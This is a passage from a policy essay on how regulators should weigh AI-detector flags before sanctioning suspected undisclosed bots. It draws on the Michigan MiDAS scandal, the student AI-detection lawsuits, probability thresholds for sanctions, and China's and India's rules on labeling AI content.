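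Refunds did not undo all the damage. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes garnished wages, repossessed cars, foreclosures and bankruptcies, and says that neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence for the accusations. Even after staff began checking the system's findings, a state audit concluded that the agency needed to tell people more clearly why it was accusing them (FOX 17, *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings*, 2016).

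Bauserman and others sued in 2015. The courts spent years deciding whether they had filed in time. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the filing period began when the state took their property, which still left one of the three named plaintiffs too late. In July 2022 the court held, 4–3, that people can recover money from the state for violations of Michigan's due process clause if no other adequate remedy exists. Two of the dissenters argued that only the legislature can create such a remedy. The third would have kept an older test, under which courts weigh several factors before allowing damages, and thought that test ruled out damages here. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, although Carr puts the number wrongly accused at about 40,000.

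MiDAS's designers chose to penalize anyone who had an unexplained discrepancy and didn't reply. A bot regulator could easily make the same choice, although MiDAS wasn't a statistical detector and its false accusations came partly from crude rules and missed letters.

### Newby v. Adelphi, and the students who lost

In November 2024, Newby, an autistic freshman at Adelphi University in New York, submitted a history essay he had worked on with a tutor from the university's support program. Turnitin, a plagiarism and AI detection service, gave it an AI score of 100%. His professor also thought the essay didn't sound like him and reported him for using AI. The university only ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop, but a second finding could have led to expulsion.

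In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (2026), the Supreme Court in Nassau County, which is a trial court despite its name, annulled the finding and ordered the university to clear his record. Judge Randy Sue Marber criticized four things:

- The professor had emailed Newby after the finding, expecting the integrity office to reach its own conclusion and encouraging him to object. The judge thought this undermined the accusation.
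- Newby never had the adviser of his choice that the university's code promised.
- The integrity officer ignored results from two other detectors, which had rated the essay as human-written.
- The same officer made the original finding and decided the appeal.

She faulted the officer for ignoring evidence that contradicted the score. She did not rule that Turnitin was unreliable, that a university can't use a detector, or that the other two detectors were right. Neither of those two results means much without an error rate. One came from a detector made by Grammarly, whose writing software the professor suspected Newby of using.

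Students have lost similar cases. The *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026), published by GradPilot, a company that sells writing help to students, lists six US suits and counts Newby's as the only clear win. In *Harris v. Hingham*, a Massachusetts federal court refused in November 2024 to make a high school raise a student's grade. Besides a detector result, the school had the file's revision history, which showed about 52 minutes of work, compared with seven to nine hours for classmates. Some of the books the student cited also didn't exist.

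Haishan Yang, a doctoral student at the University of Minnesota, lost in state and federal court after faculty members concluded that he had used AI in an exam and GPTZero flagged it. Courts also refused early orders to students suing Yale and the University of Michigan, without deciding who was right. The Michigan student alleges that her instructor gave an AI the student's outline, then treated the resemblance between the AI's essay and hers as proof. A regulator could make the same mistake by asking a chatbot to imitate a seller's advertisements and treating the resemblance as proof that AI wrote them.

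These cases are only an analogy for state penalties. Judges give schools wide discretion, and Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026) notes that they rarely overturn academic integrity findings. Marber, the judge in the Adelphi case, asked whether the university had followed its own rules and had a rational basis, without deciding who wrote the essay. Adelphi is also private, so constitutional due process doesn't bind it. A state that fines someone has to prove a violation of law. It also usually knows less about the accused than a teacher does, and it can't give the accused another exam.

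### Minimum safeguards

The failures in Michigan and at Adelphi suggest a short list of protections for anyone facing a penalty that began with a detector's flag:

1. The notice should give the score, the threshold and the error rate for people like the recipient. "Your account scored 98%" would mislead most people. The regulator could write instead that the detector flags about one human in a hundred, and that about a third of the accounts it flags belong to humans. It should send the notice by more than one route and confirm that it arrived.
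2. The seller should receive the exact messages that the detector scored, along with any results in her favor. Her expert should be able to run the same version of the software, which would usually help her more than its source code.
3. She needs enough time to find old records and get advice. Thirty days, with extensions for translation or illness, would be reasonable. Silence alone should never produce a finding.
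4. Someone independent should retest her messages at the regulator's expense, using a different method and including writing of hers that predates chatbots. Detectors make more mistakes about some groups than others, so the tester should know which groups she belongs to, if she wants to say.
5. A human should make the decision, with the authority and the time to reject the flag. A different human should decide any appeal.
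6. If the regulator was wrong, it should refund the money with interest, tell everyone who received the accusation, and pay her reasonable costs.

Human review is the easiest of these to fake. An official who gets through 300 files in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. Overturn rates are a better check on whether the review is real. In the running example, 35.3% of the flagged accounts belong to humans, so a perfect reviewer would reject that share of the flags. If the official rejects only 1%, either the detector is far better than its error rate suggests or the official is mostly accepting its flags without checking them. A regulator can find out which by mixing accounts it knows are human into the official's files.

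A correction also has to reach everyone who received the accusation. The social network may have passed the label to advertisers or a payment company, and other sites may have copied it. The regulator should keep a list of everyone it told, because the seller cannot reconstruct one. Having to compensate people it wrongly accuses also gives the regulator a reason to be careful. In Michigan, the incentive was the opposite. Michigan Public reports that a state fund financed by penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and that the legislature took $10 million from it to help balance the budget.

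### What proof of humanity is fair to ask for

Asking for a passport, which may be an investigator's first thought, is intrusive and barely helps. Like a personhood credential, a passport shows that a person exists, but not who or what sent the messages.

Asking for identity documents is most harmful when the account is political. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), Ohio had fined Margaret McIntyre $100 for handing out leaflets against a school tax without her name on them. The Supreme Court struck down the state's ban on anonymous campaign literature because people may have good reasons to hide their names, including fear of retaliation. The BOT Act covers attempts to influence votes, so a detector could flag someone who, like McIntyre, campaigns anonymously. If that person can clear themselves only by telling the government who they are, they lose their anonymity even if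 they succeed.

*McIntyre* doesn't give everyone a right to stay anonymous. The supplement seller has a weaker claim because she is taking people's money, and the law can generally require businesses to identify themselves. US courts also let plaintiffs unmask anonymous online speakers in some circumstances. In *Dendrite International v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court held that a plaintiff must try to notify the speaker and provide evidence for each element of the claim, and that the court must then weigh that evidence against the right to anonymity. A style detector's flag is evidence only of automation, so it would not meet the evidence requirement on its own. For a political account, a neutral third party could examine the account's records and report only whether a person appears to be writing.

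Several obvious tests for bots are unfair to disabled people. Dictation software can insert a whole paragraph at once, much as an agent pastes text. Word prediction produces smooth, common phrasing, and a person who types with an eye tracker may store complete replies and send them with one selection. A video call may be impossible for someone who can't speak, and many people with motor impairments would fail a timed typing test. All of these people still decide what to say. A regulator that asks for medical records to explain the software is also intruding on their privacy.

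It is fairer to let the accused person choose from several kinds of evidence:

- drafts or a version history;
- logs from her dictation or messaging software;
- an unscheduled text conversation about her own products and past orders, at her own pace;
- a sworn statement from someone who has watched her work.

None of these is conclusive, and operators can fake most of them with some effort. But they are evidence of how she writes and sends messages, which a passport isn't. GradPilot reports that William Quarterman, a student at the University of California, Davis, cleared himself in 2023 with his document's version history after GPTZero flagged him.

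Shop messages rarely have a draft history, because people type them straight into an app. Suppose 80% of honest sellers and 95% of bot operators can't produce any drafts. A lack of drafts then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, which raises the probability of a bot from 64.7% to only 68.6%. The regulator should treat good records as strong evidence for the seller but give little weight to their absence.

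### Cost and delay

Regulators have a serious objection, which is that these procedures also protect bots. In the running example, giving the 18,000 flagged bots thirty days to reply would allow a combined 540,000 more days of undisclosed selling, and a careful operator will ask for every extension. Reviewing 27,800 files at two hours each would take about 28 full-time employees a year. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Mathews*, observing that money spent protecting people who are probably undeserving may in the end come from the deserving.

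The cheapest option would be to review only the cases in which someone objects. If half of the wrongly flagged humans and a tenth of the bot operators objected, the regulator would review 6,700 cases instead of 27,800. But it would also fine 4,900 humans who never replied, and Michigan's experience suggests that many of them would have missed the letter or not understood it.

Opening fewer cases is a better way to save money. The regulator doesn't have to pursue every flag, and reviewing 500 carefully chosen accounts would take about half a working year. It can deal with urgent harm separately. If the supplement account is making dangerous health claims, the regulator can act against them under advertising law without first establishing whether a human or a bot wrote them. For other flagged accounts, it could ask the network to display a temporary notice that the operator hasn't yet confirmed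 whether the account is automated. The notice would be accurate for both humans and bots, but some honest sellers would still lose a few customers.

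## Choosing thresholds and penalties

A notice posted on a seller's profile for two weeks needs less evidence than a fine, because it does less damage if the regulator is wrong. The regulator can work out how much evidence each penalty needs by comparing the harm of penalizing a seller who complied with the harm of letting off one who didn't.

Write $p$ for the probability that the seller broke the law, $C_{fp}$ for the cost of sanctioning her if she didn't, and $C_{fn}$ for the cost of leaving her alone if she did. Sanctioning her has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_{fp}$, and doing nothing has an expected cost of $pC_{fn}$. The regulator should therefore act when $pC_{fn}$ is the larger, which means when

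$$p>\frac{C_{fp}}{C_{fp}+C_{fn}}$$

If a wrongful sanction and a missed violation are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which is how the preponderance standard is usually read. If a wrongful sanction is ten times as bad, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. The factor of ten is a moral judgment. The English jurist William Blackstone made it in the 1760s, when he wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. He was writing about crimes, though, and someone who thinks a $2,500 civil penalty is less serious might choose a factor of three, which gives 75%.

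The 64.7% probability in the running example is below both thresholds. If fining a human does ten times as much harm as missing a bot, then fining the 9,800 flagged humans does as much harm as missing 98,000 bots, more than five times the 18,000 bots that the fines would reach.

The same rule can set the detector's cut-off. The regulator should act when the odds of a violation exceed $C_{fp}/C_{fn}$. With prior odds of 1 to 49, this requires a likelihood ratio of 490 if a false positive is ten times as bad as a false negative, and 49 if they are equally bad. For a detector that catches 90% of bots, these ratios correspond to false positive rates of about 0.18% and 1.8%. A regulator could sensibly use one detector with two cut-offs, provided it checks the likelihood ratio at each cut-off and not just the average for scores above it.

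A California court could still find the seller liable at 60%. The 91% threshold is a policy for deciding which cases to bring, and prosecutors don't have to bring every case they could win.

### A ladder of sanctions

A mild measure lowers $C_{fp}$, so weaker evidence can be enough to justify it. The cost ratios in this table are illustrative, and a legislature could reasonably choose others.

| Step | Cost of a mistake, relative to a miss | Probability needed | Evidence that could be enough |
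|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor public posts | 1/19 | 5% | One flag or a credible complaint |
| Ask the operator to verify | 1/4 | 20% | One flag, with recent error rates from similar accounts |
| Display a provisional label | 1 | 50% | The same flag, a defensible base rate and a quick check of any reply |
| Order the operator to disclose | 4 | 80% | A flag plus evidence of another kind, such as instant answers to 20 investigators at once |
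| Fine the operator | 10 | 91% | Records that prove automation, responsibility and every other element |

The threshold for each enforcement step has to reflect the harm that step would do to an honest seller and the harm it would prevent if the seller is a bot. A label that no customer reads does little harm to an honest seller, but it also prevents nothing, so it isn't justified however likely the seller is to be a bot. A longer label doesn't automatically need stronger evidence, because doubling its length roughly doubles both the harm to an honest seller and the benefit to a bot's customers. Harm that the regulator can't undo, such as the loss of a business, is a better reason to raise the threshold.

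In the running example, one flag justifies a provisional label. If four-fifths of bot operators evade the detector, the probability that a flag is correct falls to 26.9%, which justifies only a request to verify.

An order to disclose is harsher than it looks, because a human who receives one by mistake can comply only by falsely stating that she is a bot. The order should let her show instead that she runs the account herself.

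The 91% threshold for a fine applies to the whole violation, including the intent that California's BOT Act requires. In the earlier example, the chance of that intent was 80%, so even certainty about automation would leave the probability of a violation no higher than 80%. In that case, no detector could justify a fine under the Act by itself.

### China's three labels

China has used graded labels since September 2025. Its *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025; unofficial English text from AGORA) require platforms to word their notices according to the evidence.

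| Evidence the platform has | What the notice tells users |
|---|---|
| The file's metadata identifies it as AI-generated | The content is AI-generated |
| No such metadata, but the uploader declares that it is AI-generated | It might be AI-generated |
| Neither, but the platform detects a visible AI label or other traces | It is suspected of being AI-generated |

An uploader's admission counts for less than metadata, perhaps because a platform can check metadata more easily. A detector's result leads only to the word "suspected", which is about as much as one flag can support.

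The Measures leave penalties to other laws and contain no appeal route. They prohibit harming others through improper labeling, but include no process for people to get a wrong label removed from their content. The Chinese law paper *AIGC标识义务的检视与定位* ("Review and Positioning of AIGC Labeling Obligations") lists the lack of remedies as one of the Measures' defects and calls for principles on handling wrong labels.

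Platforms also impose sanctions under their own terms, and these can be much harsher than a label. The Beijing Internet Court described one dispute in *案例丨平台认定用户发布内容为AI生成应当承担解释说明义务* (2026). A user surnamed Tang had posted a short answer. The platform decided it contained undeclared AI text, hid it and barred him from posting for a day. His appeal to the platform failed, so he sued for breach of contract. The platform said software and then a human reviewer had identified the text as AI-generated, but refused to explain how, citing technical secrets.

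The Beijing Internet Court ruled for Tang. It held that the platform could check posts for AI content but needed a reasonable basis for its findings. The court considered it unrealistic to expect drafts of an answer written on the spot, but said the platform had to give some explanation because it controlled the software and its results. It ordered the platform to restore the answer and delete the violation from Tang's record.

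Upstream News's *原创内容被判“AI生成未标识” 用户把平台告了* (2026) reports that the court advised platforms to match sanctions to the severity of the violation, from warnings to limits on features to suspension. The court also recommended that platforms give reasons for their decisions and make it easy to appeal. This advice is not binding, but it covers much of what the Measures leave out.

Tang's experience is not unusual. Qian (2026), in *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, reports complaints from people whose posts were flagged although they had written them themselves using popular templates. Digital artists have livestreamed their work to prove that a human made it. Many AI videos, however, remained unlabeled. China's mandatory technical standard specifies details such as the size of a visible label, but no binding standard sets how accurately platforms must detect AI content.

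A 2026 campaign by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). These totals cover fake news, impersonation and violent content as well as labeling violations, so they don't show how many cases depended on a detector or how many were mistakes.

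The regulator's notice, *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), also lists accounts that advertised software that runs social media accounts while imitating real people. Investigators could prove that offense from the advertisements.

### Making users declare

India's rules, in force since 20 February 2026, put more weight on declarations. According to SCC Online (2026), a large social media platform must ask the user whether a post is synthetic and verify the answer before the post goes live. Mondaq describes the verification as a proactive technical duty. If the declaration or the check shows that the post is synthetic, the platform must label it. Unlike China's rules, India's have no separate wording for suspected content.

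Singh (2026) reports in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* that the definition covers audio and visual material and excludes routine good-faith edits. The supplement account's portrait could therefore need a label in India, but its written messages would not.

China now also requires people who upload short videos to choose one of six tags, including "contains AI-generated content" and "no label needed" (CCTV News, *六类标注必选其一 短视频溯源监管再加码*, 2026). When CCTV News reporters tested 12 platforms, two still let them publish without choosing a tag. Platforms corrected or added labels about 1.275 million times in roughly two months, according to Beijing News's *中央网信办从严处置一批短视频内容标注不规范的账号和平台* (2026). That count covers all six tags, and the cases the regulator publicized involved staged dramas, not AI.

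A compulsory declaration helps a regulator because an operator who hides a bot has to make a false statement rather than stay silent. The regulator still has to prove that the statement is false, but a proven false answer to a direct question is much better evidence of intent than a missing notice.

### What a $2,500 fine deters

Suppose California fined every flagged account in the running example $2,500, counting one violation per account. It would wrongly charge 9,800 people a total of $24.5 million. At a 90% detection rate, an undisclosed bot's operator would expect to pay $2,250. When evasion cuts detection to 18%, the expected fine falls to $450. If hiding the bot brings in more than that in extra sales, an operator who cares only about money will hide it.

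The economist Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that a larger fine can make up for a smaller chance of getting caught. Catching people is expensive and collecting fines is cheap, so society can save money by catching fewer offenders and fining them more. At an 18% detection rate, a fine of $12,500 would restore the expected fine to $2,250.

But that 18% is an average across careless operators, whom the detector catches 90% of the time, and careful ones, whom it never catches. A $12,500 fine raises a careless operator's expected payment to $11,250 and leaves a careful operator's at zero. The fine also gives careless operators a stronger reason to buy a humanizer.

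Larger fines also increase the burden on innocent people. At $12,500 each, the 9,800 wrongly fined humans would owe $122.5 million, and a typical human seller's expected fine would rise from $25 to $125. The economist Ivan Png analyzed such mistakes in *Optimal Subsidies and Damages in the Presence of Judicial Error* (1986). Wrongful liability makes complying less worthwhile, because someone who gives up a bot and writes her own messages still risks a fine. It can also drive honest people out of business.

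Png's remedy combines higher damages with a subsidy for everyone who takes part in the activity. Here the subsidy would have to be about $125 per account, or $125 million for a million accounts. That would cover honest sellers' average loss, but one who had to pay $12,500 would still lose $12,375.

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow questions whether to use a fixed probability threshold at all. In *Burden of Proof* (2012), he argues that the standard should depend on how much it deters harmful acts and discourages innocent ones. The probability of guilt in the cases that reach a court is a poor guide to either effect. For example, if fines worked so well that bots fell from 2% of accounts to 0.5%, an account with the same flag would have only a 31% chance of being a bot. A regulator with a fixed threshold might then have to stop issuing fines, and the bots could return.

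This is a good objection to applying the cost formula mechanically, but a weaker argument for fining people on a flag alone, since 69% of those fined would not have used AI.

Fining only after a full investigation protects honest sellers much better, but it deters very little. Of 500 flagged accounts, about 324 would be bots. If the regulator proved 80% of those cases, it would impose 259 fines among 20,000 bots, an expected fine of about $32 per bot. Raising the expected fine back to $2,250 at that detection rate would take a fine of roughly $174,000, which few small sellers could pay. Publicity might lead sellers to overestimate the risk, but probably not by the factor of seventy needed to make up the difference.

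### Honest sellers who call themselves bots

The BOT Act protects anyone who gives a clear notice, so a human can avoid the risk of a penalty by labeling herself a bot. Most would have no reason to, since a 1% chance of a $2,500 fine costs $25 on average, while a label might cost a seller $50 a week in lost sales.

Someone whose plain English the detector flags 60% of the time, however, would expect to lose $1,500 per scan, or $3,000 a year with two scans. That is more than the label's $2,600 cost, so non-native speakers might be among the first to accept the label.

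Such labels would soon become uninformative. If all 20,000 bots and just 5% of the 980,000 humans displayed one, 71% of the labeled accounts would belong to humans. Something similar has happened in California under Proposition 65, which requires businesses to warn people about exposure to listed carcinogens. Many businesses post the warning without testing because posting a sign costs less than a lawsuit.

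A label can also help a deceptive operator. Zhang (2026), in *标注“AI生成”为何依然拦不住虚假信息？*, describes Chinese accounts featuring "Xiaohai", a poor boy from a single-parent family who sold goods to sympathetic older viewers. The accounts disclosed in small print that he was AI-generated, but some viewers missed the label or didn't understand it, and one took a train to visit him. Zhang argues that the label had become a pass for fraud. A safe harbor should therefore protect an operator only from penalties for nondisclosure and leave the rules against false advertising in force.

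### Regulating providers and platforms

A regulator that acts against providers often doesn't need a detector. In a September 2026 case, a company in Sichuan ran a small app inside WeChat that offered AI conversations and images. *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases* (HexCode, 2026) reports that the app added neither visible labels nor the required metadata, and that exported files lacked visible labels too. The company had also skipped a mandatory security assessment, and the regulator ordered the app offline. An inspector could confirm all the labeling failures by using the app and opening a downloaded file.

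This approach can also be applied to large companies. Reuters reported in April 2026 that the same regulator had ordered three ByteDance services (the video apps Jianying and Maoxiang and the website Jimeng AI) to comply with the labeling rules.

Platforms are harder to judge because they classify other people's accounts, but a regulator can audit their error rates. The regulator might build 1,000 undisclosed bots that talk only to investigators, and recruit 3,100 volunteers who run their own accounts. If the platform flags 850 of the bots, its true positive rate is 85%, give or take about 2 percentage points. If it flags none of the volunteers, its false positive rate is probably below 0.1%. The law could base the platform's penalty on how far it falls short of a published standard, and nobody in the sample would face an accusation. The test accounts would have to resemble the platform's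 other accounts and be unrecognizable to the platform as tests.

The audit has to measure both how often a platform misses fakes and how often it wrongly labels real posts. A platform that breaks India's rules can lose its legal protection from liability for what users post, according to Singh, so a missed fake could be very costly. A wrong label may only annoy one user. If the platform puts those costs at $1,000 and $10, its best threshold is 10/1,010, so it will label any post with more than about a 1% chance of being fake. A law that penalizes only misses encourages this over-labeling, and publishing the number of accounts removed doesn't reveal it.

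Individuals still need protection when a platform makes the decision. Qian reports that Rednote, a Chinese social network, took action against more than 800,000 AI-managed accounts in the first four months of 2026. Even if 99% of those decisions were right, about 8,000 were wrong, and the owners of those accounts needed a way to appeal.

Provider rules also miss some bots. An operator can run an open-weight model on her own computer, or use a foreign service that doesn't mark its output. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0, which serves customers outside China, adds no visible watermark by default, and Qian notes that Chinese users can reach it through a VPN. Platforms could catch some of these bots, but the BOT Act places no duty on them, so California would need a new law to make them do so. Until then, the state can act against the operator of a homemade bot only by proving a case against that person.
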